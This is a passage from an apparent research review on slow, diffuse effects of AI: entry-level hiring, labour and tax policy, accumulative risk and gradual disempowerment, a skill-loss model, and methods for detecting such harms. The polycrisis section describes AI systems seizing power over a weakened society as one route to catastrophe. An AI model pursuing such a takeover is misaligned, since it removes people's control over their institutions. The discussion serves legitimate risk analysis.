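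Studies of individual companies are more encouraging. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew when firms used AI for some purposes, such as computer security, and shrank when they used it for others, such as administrative work. But a firm that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from competitors, whose job losses don't appear in its figures. Genre and Parpais, however, report a survey in which managers at some 7,000 French firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

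There is fairly good evidence from France and the United States that young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind. There is much less evidence on how much of this is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their 19% as an estimate of AI's effect.

### How AI changes work inside a job

Two studies of programmers help explain why companies using AI could need fewer juniors but still need experienced staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

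This apparent large gain with no loss of quality depends on two measures, and both have weaknesses. A programmer told to double the number of changes can split one change into two. A company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, and poor code can work for years before it becomes hard to maintain.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

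One explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast raises the number of releases by only 30%, because the rest takes as long as before. Such a company has less need for beginners to write simple code and more need for people who can judge it. Neither study measured whether employers hired fewer juniors, so the link to hiring is plausible but unproven.

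### Whether fewer juniors will mean fewer experts

Most people who can judge code, contracts or scans learned to do so in junior jobs. In Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026), experts warn of a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders breaks down. This is still a hypothesis, because ChatGPT is only four years old and nobody has yet followed a generation of workers to see whether reduced entry-level hiring leads to a shortage of experts.

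A shortage of experts would take a long time to become visible. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, 40 of whom retire each year, and it takes ten years to train a replacement. If employers cut junior hiring by a fifth today, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for ten years. After that, only 32 new experts arrive each year to replace the 40 who retire, and 20 years from now the profession has 920. Employers who raised hiring again then would wait another ten years for the first additional experts.

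No single employer has much reason to train more juniors than it needs. A law firm that did so would have to pay their salaries, and a competitor could hire them away once they were useful. The profession can therefore train too few people even if each firm behaves sensibly, which makes this a structural risk. The shortage would add to any decline in skill among people who already have jobs.

This might not happen, for several reasons. If AI takes over expert work too, the profession may need only 900 experts. Pay would rise as experts became scarce, which would encourage firms to train or keep more of them. People might also learn in new ways, for example at small start-ups, which the payroll data largely leave out. The argument is strongest where people can become experts only through supervised practice and where mistakes do serious harm, as in surgery. It is weaker for work that people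 can learn alone and test easily.

### Layoff notices and reports on AI

The rules on frontier models do not address hiring. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026), from the Brussels think tank EPC, calls the EU AI Act a first step and argues that AI's wider economic effects need new policies. Most existing labour policies protect people who lose a job, but the studies suggest that AI has mainly affected people who were never hired.

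American employers with 100 or more staff must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. In March 2025 New York added a question to its notice form asking whether automation was a reason, and in the first few months no employer said it was. Companies may have been telling the truth or avoiding attention. Others have an incentive to overstate AI's role, and Gizmodo notes that critics accuse some companies of blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

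The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner introduced in the Senate in November 2025, would require large companies to report layoffs due to AI every quarter. Companies would also have to report positions they leave unfilled because of AI, which makes the bill one of the few proposals that address reduced hiring. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

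Advance notice helps people who are laid off. In Sweden, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues found in *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* that workers entitled to longer notice went on to better-paid jobs. Reports on unfilled posts would be less reliable, because a manager who hires 10 people instead of 15 may not know whether the cause was AI, high interest rates or weak sales. A government could learn more by asking every employer how many people it hired, by age and occupation, and leaving researchers to work out the causes.

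### Training and apprenticeships

Results from training programmes vary widely. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that select applicants and train them for particular industries with good jobs. Participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after training. In a large trial of the general federal system, by contrast, offering people money for training on top of help from staff did not raise their earnings within 30 months. Training works better when employers want the skill, but that demand is hard to predict while AI is changing it.

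Apprenticeships deal more directly with a shortage of junior posts, because the training comes with a job. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to plan for more than a million new apprentices a year. Experience in Europe suggests that funding details will matter more than the target.

Since 2017, Britain has charged large employers a levy of 0.5% of their payroll, which they can spend on apprenticeships. The number of new apprentices in England fell from about 495,000 to 376,000 in the first full year, partly because companies used the money for longer and more advanced courses, often for existing staff. The government has since restricted funding for master's-level apprenticeships to younger people. In 2020, France began paying employers up to €8,000 for each new apprentice, and the number of new apprentices a year rose from about 370,000 in 2019 to more than 800,000 in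 2022. Many of the additional apprentices were students in higher education, some of whom would have found work anyway, and France has since cut the payments.

### Income insurance

Unemployment insurance normally depends on past earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job receives nothing in most of the United States. It can be designed differently, as in Denmark, where new graduates can join an insurance fund and claim a reduced benefit. Such a benefit would support graduates while they look for work, but it would not give them the work experience they lack.

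Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and accept a worse-paid one. The United States offered it to workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade, covering half the difference in pay up to $10,000 over two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total, and estimated that the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the cost.

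That programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, and Congress would have to revive it and extend it to jobs lost to AI. Proving that AI caused a job loss would again be difficult. A simpler version would cover anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, but would cost more. It would be more useful if AI leads to layoffs than it would be now, when the people who have fallen behind are mostly under 26.

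### Taxes and hiring incentives

American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, or $4,590 a year for a junior employee earning $60,000, but no such tax on a subscription to an AI service. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that all taxes together took more than 25% of the return on labour but only about 5% of the return on equipment and software. Congress widened this gap in July 2025 by letting companies immediately deduct the full cost of equipment and domestically developed software.

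One response is to tax automation. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" in October 2025, but Congress has not adopted one. South Korea's 2017 reform, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for investment in automation. A government would struggle to decide which AI subscriptions replace workers and which help them, and a tax on all of them could reduce employment. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Curtis, Garrett and colleagues found that the American factories that gained most from a tax break for equipment bought more machines and also hired more workers.

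Cutting the payroll tax on young workers avoids having to define automation. Sweden roughly halved this tax between 2007 and 2009, and Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) found that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points. The cut is expensive because employers also receive the subsidy for young people they would have employed anyway. If half of all young people already have jobs and the subsidy raises that share by 2.5 points, the government subsidises 21 jobs for each one it creates. Sweden later abolished the cut.

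A more ambitious aim is to encourage AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson proposed taxing labour and equipment more equally and funding research on tools that help people do more. The American payroll study gives this idea some support, since young workers fared worst where people used AI to automate tasks. However, the same model can assist workers or replace them, depending on how a company uses it. A company can give an assistant to ten junior analysts, or give it to two senior ones and hire no juniors. Incentives for deployers would therefore probably have more effect than incentives for developers.

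### Why testing a model cannot settle its effect on jobs

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure which tasks it completes and how much time it saves, but not whether employers will hire more people or fewer. Suppose a model lets programmers do the same work in half the time. If customers buy the same amount of software, companies need half as many programmers. If lower prices lead customers to buy three times as much, companies need 50% more. The outcome depends on how much software customers buy at the new price, which the developer cannot observe before release.

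The effect also depends on how many companies adopt the model, whether they use it to cut costs or expand, and what their competitors do. All of this takes years, and by then employers will be using newer models. Even with payroll records for millions of people, researchers still disagree about AI's effect more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for governments, which may entrench policies that don't work if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

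Developers have data on how people use their models, which would help researchers study effects on work after release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate automation from assistance only because Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people give to Claude. If other developers published similar data by occupation, researchers could check whether the pattern holds for the models most people use.

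## How small effects could add up to a catastrophe

A society can probably cope with fewer junior jobs, less careful checking or heavier reliance on chatbots if it faces only one of them. Several researchers argue that such effects could together lead to disaster, by leaving society too weak to recover from a shock or by gradually reducing people's influence over the institutions they depend on. These researchers are concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers, which is far larger than the 50-death threshold in SB 53.

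### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up similarly, through greenhouse gas emissions that each make almost no difference. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead describes what she calls decisive risk, a sudden event such as a superintelligent system seizing control while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

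In her account, separate AI systems first cause local problems, such as fake videos, hacked household devices and lost jobs. These problems spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and make each other worse. For example, a government that expands surveillance may provoke resistance, and then respond with more surveillance. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

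Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, while false stories that were already circulating make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

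The trigger in this scenario, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. Some of the earlier problems, such as engineered pathogens, also involve deliberate misuse rather than diffuse effects. The scenario therefore supports the claim that small effects can determine how bad a catastrophe becomes better than it supports the claim that they can cause one by themselves.

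Small effects could add up to a catastrophe by making society less able to recover from shocks. As an invented example, if a major shock happens once a century on average and society fails to recover from one in a hundred of them, the risk of collapse is 1 in 10,000 a year. If distrust, poverty and lost skills raise the failure rate to one in ten, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000 a year, even though shocks are no more common. In this example, a developer could prevent any increase in dangerous attacks and still leave the overall risk ten times as high.

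### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path to catastrophe that needs no triggering event. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on human labour, thought and cooperation. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, that dependence disappears and people's deliberate control weakens.

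Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may compete for those too. Money would then flow mainly to whoever owns or controls the AI, and companies could earn more by supplying other automated businesses than by supplying households.

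Culture has depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that destroyed its believers' communities tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, an idea could spread without healthy human communities to carry it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so the personality entered the training data of later models, some of which can easily imitate it. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because AI models reproduce it well.

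States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue are the closest precedent for a state without this dependence, and Kulveit and colleagues note that they can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by AI profits and protected by automated police would need its citizens even less. The precedent isn't decisive, because Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

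A company that insists that humans make decisions may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. This pressure could lead people to hand over control even if no AI system disobeys anyone or seeks power. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the extreme one, automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

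One remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them, so the problem would move from the economy to the state. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't prove that redistribution would fail. Pensioners already live partly on public money and have considerable political influence. However, the governments that pay them still rely on other people's work.

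The argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything, including the work that remains after each round of automation. The hiring studies in the previous section are far from showing this.

### Why harms might be worse together

Kasirzadeh says that disruptions amplify each other, but her account of how they do so is fairly abstract. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds a more specific mechanism, which is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with the others. This can happen in four ways:

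- unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens governments
- dealing with one harm uses up staff and money needed for another, as Covid did in British hospitals
- wealthy people can protect themselves from much of the damage, so they have less reason to act
- disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong

Bales then describes three routes from a weakened society to an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain lasting control, people could hand over so many decisions that nobody steers society any more, or AI systems could seize power. The last route connects accumulative risk to decisive risk, because a takeover attempt that a well-functioning society would defeat might succeed against one that was divided and already relied on AI for its main decisions. Even someone who worries only about a sudden takeover therefore has a reason to care about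 diffuse effects.

| Account | What builds up | What completes the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | Little that affects society beforehand | A sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Disruptions that weaken society | A shock from which society can't recover |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions' independence from people | No single event |
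| Bales's polycrisis | Harms that reduce the capacity to respond | Concentrated power, loss of control or a takeover |

Bales claims only that this path is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. AI might strengthen defences against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. Harms can also offset each other, for example if a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other kinds of damage. The mechanism does not establish how often harms would reinforce each other rather than cancel out.

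### A model of skill loss with a tipping point

Park and colleagues, whose model of required practice appeared earlier, try to put numbers on one kind of weakening. The equation given there describes how skill, H, changes on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on D, the share of work that people hand to AI. The full model also lets D change. If everyone delegates to the same extent, it does so at the rate

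γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as human skill. The constant γ sets how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI and themselves, and δ sets how strongly they copy each other. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are. Delegating reduces their skill, which widens the gap and makes them delegate still more.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable end points. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or lose all skill and delegate everything. A tipping point separates the two, and it moves as AI improves. If learning is as fast as forgetting and γ equals δ, the tipping point is at 72% of full skill and 22% delegation when AI capability is 0.5, and at 95% of full skill and 5% delegation when it is 0.9. A population with less skill and more delegation than at the tipping point moves towards complete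 dependence. When K reaches 1, the end point with full skill and no delegation is no longer stable.

Park and colleagues report a critical threshold at a capability of about 0.85, which they got from simulations rather than by solving the equations. Each simulation had 100 people, with random variation that can push some of them past the tipping point early.

| AI capability (K) | Average skill at the end |
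|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when other settings changed, such as the speeds of learning and forgetting. But the simulated people began with an average skill of 0.8, so the steep fall comes soon after the AI overtakes them. In a model with two end points, the starting skill helps determine the result, so a profession that started with more or less skill could have a different threshold.

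### Why recovery is slow in the model

In the paper's model, someone who delegates everything loses a fixed proportion of their remaining skill in each period. Relearning starts slowly under the model's assumption that people need some skill to gain more. With AI removed completely and learning set to the paper's baseline values, going from 1% to 10% of full skill takes about 36 time units, while gaining nine percentage points in the middle of the scale takes about seven.

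If forgetting is as fast as learning, people fall from 99% of full skill to 1% in about 90 units of time and need nearly 170 to recover. This difference is too small to support the claim by Park and colleagues that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. In their supplement, they give the time from no skill to half of full skill as about 2,000 units, but solving their equation gives about 92. If learning is three times as fast as forgetting, roughly the ratio they fitted to school mathematics scores, recovery without AI would be faster than the loss.

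The model's equation for delegation provides a stronger reason for lasting dependence. People with almost no skill see that the AI is far better than they are, so they have no reason to stop using it and start practising. A society could therefore get stuck even if its members could relearn quite quickly. In the model, an unreliable AI helps because it forces people to practise. When the AI's capability was 0.9, making it unavailable a quarter of the time raised final skill from 0.127 to 0.346.

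### What rests on data and what on assumption

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from four fields.

| Field | Loss that they used | Fitted forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% after four sessions with AI | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Finding one's way | 30% over three years of GPS use | 0.01 per month |
| Flying | 38% over about 20 years of automation | 0.002 per month |

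Each rate comes from a single observation, so the equation was almost certain to fit. The flying figure is also a rough conversion. In the original study, 38% of pilots failed certain tests of awareness, which Park and colleagues treated as an average skill loss of 38%. The Polish colonoscopy result may not reflect a loss of skill, for the reasons given earlier.

A larger test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries. The model fitted them well with only three adjustable numbers, but the test measured internet use instead of delegation. Using the internet is very different from having a machine do one's mathematics, and scores may have fallen because of the pandemic or changes in what schools taught. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not prove cause and effect.

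Nobody has observed the threshold or the two end points. They follow from the form of the equations, including the assumption that learning depends on existing skill. Park and colleagues agree that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not these predictions, and call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

Linking it to real AI systems is harder still. They estimated K by dividing models' scores on professional and academic tests by human experts' scores. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, which would mean many professions passed the threshold more than three years ago. The studies of doctors described earlier do not show a collapse, although they are too short and small to rule out a slow one. Test scores are also a poor measure of whether a machine can do someone's job.

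Even a complete loss of unaided skill would not be a catastrophe while the AI kept working. Good AI alone does not cause that loss. Calculators, for example, are nearly perfect at arithmetic, but they count as safe in the model because they do so little of most people's work. People can also use the time AI saves to develop another skill, though in an extended version of the model this helps only until AI becomes good at that skill too. The model is best understood as describing one of the weaknesses in Kasirzadeh's chain, which would become dangerous if a shock disabled the AI and nobody could take over.

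### Whether people would notice and push back

These accounts may underestimate how people react to harm. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that limits them. On Jedlička's reading, society in both accounts slides towards disaster without serious opposition, as if technology developed by its own logic and people had no part in shaping it.

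Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička points out that the workers under threat today are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries also differ in their labour protections and in how tightly they control companies, so the same decline is unlikely to happen everywhere at once. The expectation of powerful AI could cause enough upheaval to change how it is developed before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

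The critique is partly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, though they expect automated surveillance and policing to make it less effective. They also argue that noticing the process may not be enough to stop it, because companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Their example is the tobacco industry, which did this for decades.

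But the tobacco example also supports Jedlička. Governments did eventually restrict smoking, though decades late and after millions of deaths, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in the early 2020s. The difference with AI is that people might lose the means of correction, such as strikes and tax revenue, during the delay.

Resistance would not necessarily make society safer, since riots and wars are part of the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only brief effects, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. He identifies mechanisms that could lead to other outcomes, but he doesn't establish which outcome is most likely.

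### Why a warning might not come

People often demand stricter rules after an accident. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that with accumulative risk, such an accident may not happen in time to prevent a catastrophe. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept working and regulators had little reason to intervene. By the time failures began to spread, the whole system was fragile.

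Caution can also fail when a regulator judges each decision separately. If every new use of AI adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, a regulator that rejects only risks above 1% will approve them all. After 10,000 approvals, the combined chance is nearly 10%. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle, which requires avoiding a sufficiently likely grave harm, leaves open whether to apply it to one decision or to the whole series.

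Kasirzadeh replies to two other objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more connected, as Covid showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since economies recovered and scientists shared what they learned across borders. The second objection is that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. She replies that complexity is a reason to monitor it more closely. That is a sensible research plan, but she does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against her hypothesis.

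People seem to notice some slow effects of AI sooner than others. Some school districts restricted AI without waiting for a disaster, but the lawsuits against OpenAI are compelling in large part because they involve severe injuries, and economists still disagree about AI's effect on hiring. Society therefore seems more likely to correct harms with identifiable victims than a gradual loss of skill or influence, which matters most in these accounts.

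### What this means for sorting risks

Diffuse effects and catastrophic risks cause harm in different ways, but the harm can be equally large. One of the five tests for telling them apart separates single events from many small changes. Anyone using that test therefore also needs to check whether the small changes could make a later event much worse or remove people's ability to reverse course.

Most diffuse effects probably could not add up to a catastrophe. A flattering chatbot that makes quarrels last longer does harm, but there is no clear path from that harm to the collapse of society. However, if engineers lose the ability to restart a power grid without AI, a blackout that would have lasted two days could last two months.

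SB 53 could cover a frontier model's attack on the grid, but not the earlier loss of skill, even if that loss caused most of the deaths. Gradual disempowerment would never meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk because it involves no single incident.

Intervening at the start of such a path is also difficult. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from generally capable AI to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford basic necessities. People want the capabilities at the start of that path, so a regulator can't simply treat them as a hazard to remove. Most of the protection has to come later, through decisions about how society adopts AI and whether people who lose their income can still meet their needs.

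## Detecting slow effects and adapting to them

If most protection against slow harm has to come after people start using AI, somebody has to notice the harm first. Regulators and developers mostly rely on incident reports and pre-release tests of models, neither of which can detect a small change in how well people do their work.

### Why incident reports and tests miss small changes

Suppose the contracts that lawyers at one firm check contain 200 serious errors a year, and the lawyers miss 5% of them. If an AI assistant raises that share to 6%, they miss 12 errors instead of 10. Chance alone often changes the number missed in a year by three or more, so nobody at the firm could tell that anything had changed.

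Staff also report only the errors they eventually discover, and they rarely know whether the assistant contributed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI often causes harm much less directly than smoking does, and through less well understood mechanisms. Incident files also leave out the errors that staff caught in time. A rise in reports could therefore mean that people are missing more errors, doing more work or reporting more conscientiously.

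Tests before release examine the model, so they can miss slow effects, which depend on what people do after months of relying on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied persuasion and emotional dependence as well as weapons and hacking. But AISI limited its work on society to effects closely linked to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects" (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025).

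### How many cases a study needs

To compare work done with and without AI, a researcher can estimate the number of cases needed in each group, n, with this formula:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The usual 5% significance level gives z₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives z₂ = 0.84. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 8,150 cases in each group. The number of cases needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

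| Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 31,200 |

A case here is an error that somebody could catch. If one contract in 20 contains such an error, each group would have to check 163,000 contracts. Researchers can avoid this by planting errors, which also lets them identify the ones that everybody missed.

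The formula assumes that cases are independent, but one careless lawyer may miss many errors. If each lawyer checks 50 cases and results from the same lawyer have a correlation of 0.02, the study needs almost twice as many cases, or about 320 lawyers in each group. Few firms could run a study this large, but a professional body or a large hospital network could.

### Introducing AI at different times

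A large study still needs a fair comparison. Suppose ten hospitals start using an AI system this year and ten others wait until next year. The share of errors that doctors miss rises from 5% to 6.5% in the first ten hospitals and from 5% to 5.5% in the others. Something other than AI, such as a staff shortage, probably explains the half-point rise that both groups share, so the best estimate of AI's effect is one percentage point. This estimate is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is more likely if researchers randomly choose which hospitals start first.

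The Polish colonoscopy study lacked such a comparison, because all four centres introduced AI at about the same time. If two of them had waited a year, the researchers would have had a better chance of separating AI's effect from that of the suspended screening programme.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used this method in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the call-centre study mentioned earlier. The company gave more than 5,000 agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. When the software failed unexpectedly, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it. At least in this job, people seem to have learned from the assistant rather than lost skill.

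Developers could produce similar evidence by giving a new model to a random group of users first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages to give society time to prepare. If users got access in random order, each stage would also be an experiment.

### Testing people without AI

To find out whether a skill is weakening, researchers can test people before they start using AI and retest them every six or twelve months, with no AI allowed during any test. Retesting the same people reduces the number needed, because differences in ability between them matter less. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.8, comparing how much two groups changed takes 40% as many people as comparing their scores once.

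The recent Norwegian colonoscopy trial lacked a comparison group that never used AI, which would have helped its researchers tell a loss of skill from ordinary learning. In written tests, using new questions each time stops people from improving by remembering the old ones.

A good test must also cover the skill people need when AI fails. If a law firm tests only whether staff can write a contract unaided, it would not learn whether they still notice a missing clause in one that AI wrote.

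### Following people through surveys

Surveys can reach people employers would not test. In AISI's representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily. If AISI repeated the survey and found that 5% did so daily, the increase could easily be due to chance, even though one percentage point of British adults is more than half a million people.

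Surveying the same people repeatedly can also show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. This lets researchers check whether loneliness preceded chatbot use or followed it, although a third cause could still lead to both.

Many people also drop out of long studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, of whom only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers found that sustained AI companionship predicted less human interaction, which in turn predicted lower well-being. They corrected for dropout by estimating how people who returned differed from those who didn't, but this correction depends on assumptions about why people left. Some may have stopped answering because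 they had become very isolated, and others because they had made new friends and deleted the app.

AISI also used service outages to look for dependence. During one, hourly posts in a Reddit community for Character.AI users rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many described anxiety or restlessness. People who post there are probably more attached to the service than most users, so the surge doesn't measure how common dependence is.

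### Analysing conversations without reading them

Developers have the most detailed records of how people use chatbots. Anthropic analyses its own with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which Sharma and colleagues also used. The tool works in four steps:

- Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers the researchers' questions about it, such as whether the user challenged an answer
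- software groups similar answers together
- the tool discards groups with too few conversations or users
- Claude describes the remaining groups, and researchers see only these descriptions and the totals

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models), design studies with this tool. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the Stanford team, people usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it word for word. This is mildly reassuring about automation bias, but someone can rewrite a paragraph without checking whether it is true.

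METR's sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model so that the team could compare the two periods. This comparison is weaker than a staggered introduction if all users can switch to the new model at once, because there is no group still waiting for the model to compare them with.

The outside teams could publish unwelcome findings, but they faced other limits. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the samples excluded business accounts, which many hospitals and law firms would use. Each study also drew a fresh random sample, so the teams couldn't see whether the same person checked Claude's answers less after a year. When researchers ask Claude about the conversations, its answers depend heavily on how they phrase the question. If they ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name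 a problem even where there was none.

Tracking individuals would answer more questions about slow effects but expose more about each person. Anthropic can already do this in a limited way through interviews that its AI conducts with volunteers. It may combine a volunteer's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and compare that person's interviews over time.

Even studies that publish only totals carry some privacy risk. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London audited the data from the three studies and could not identify any user. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes that the audit was strict enough and concludes that such tools' current protections are insufficient. Anthropic plans to require more users in each group before it shares a result. That would make people harder to identify but also hide rare problems, such as delusions.

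### Who holds the data and who can see it

Researchers often need data from two organisations that have little reason to share it. For example, a chatbot's developer can see that a doctor asked it about a scan, and the hospital may later learn that the diagnosis was wrong.

| Data | Who holds it | What outside researchers can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on personal accounts | Developers | Published totals, or results from an approved project |
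| Conversations on business accounts | Developers and employers | Some published totals |
| Errors in professional work | Hospitals, firms and their insurers | Whatever the organisation agrees to share |
| Tools that AI agents can use | Public websites, for tools released openly | The tools and often the number of downloads |

Developers give most access voluntarily. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives regularly updated totals showing how people with personal accounts use ChatGPT, based on messages since July 2024. In June, OpenAI also started a programme for outside economists, who propose projects for it to choose from (OpenAI (2026), *Introducing the OpenAI Economic Research Exchange*). A developer that chooses the projects can favour harmless questions, even if it never interferes with the results.

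Researchers can also use sources other than the developers. AISI's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 publicly available tools that let AI agents take actions such as editing files or moving money. Researchers can spot a new use in public tools months before companies mention it in a survey. However, the tools show what agents could do, not what happened to the people relying on them.

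The strongest legal right of access comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. From January 2027, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data from OpenAI to study ChatGPT's risks to society and whether its safeguards work. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers without this approval, including those at nonprofits, can also request data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This public data will be of little use for studying dependence, because most conversations are private. Even approved researchers may not get ordinary chats, because it is unsettled whether the Act's duties extend beyond ChatGPT's search function.

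SB 53 and the RAISE Act give researchers no comparable right. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs, but only for six months, which is too short to reveal a decline over several years. Under European data protection law, people can obtain their own conversations from a developer and give them to researchers. Volunteers may differ from other users, but this is one of the few ways to follow individuals for years without the developer's cooperation.

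### How societal adaptation works

Once researchers have found a harm, governments and organisations can respond without changing the model. Bernardi and colleagues call this societal adaptation, and compare it to building flood defences in addition to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. They expect restrictions on models to become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers can build a dangerous model. Restrictions can also block good uses, such as a medical student's questions about viruses.

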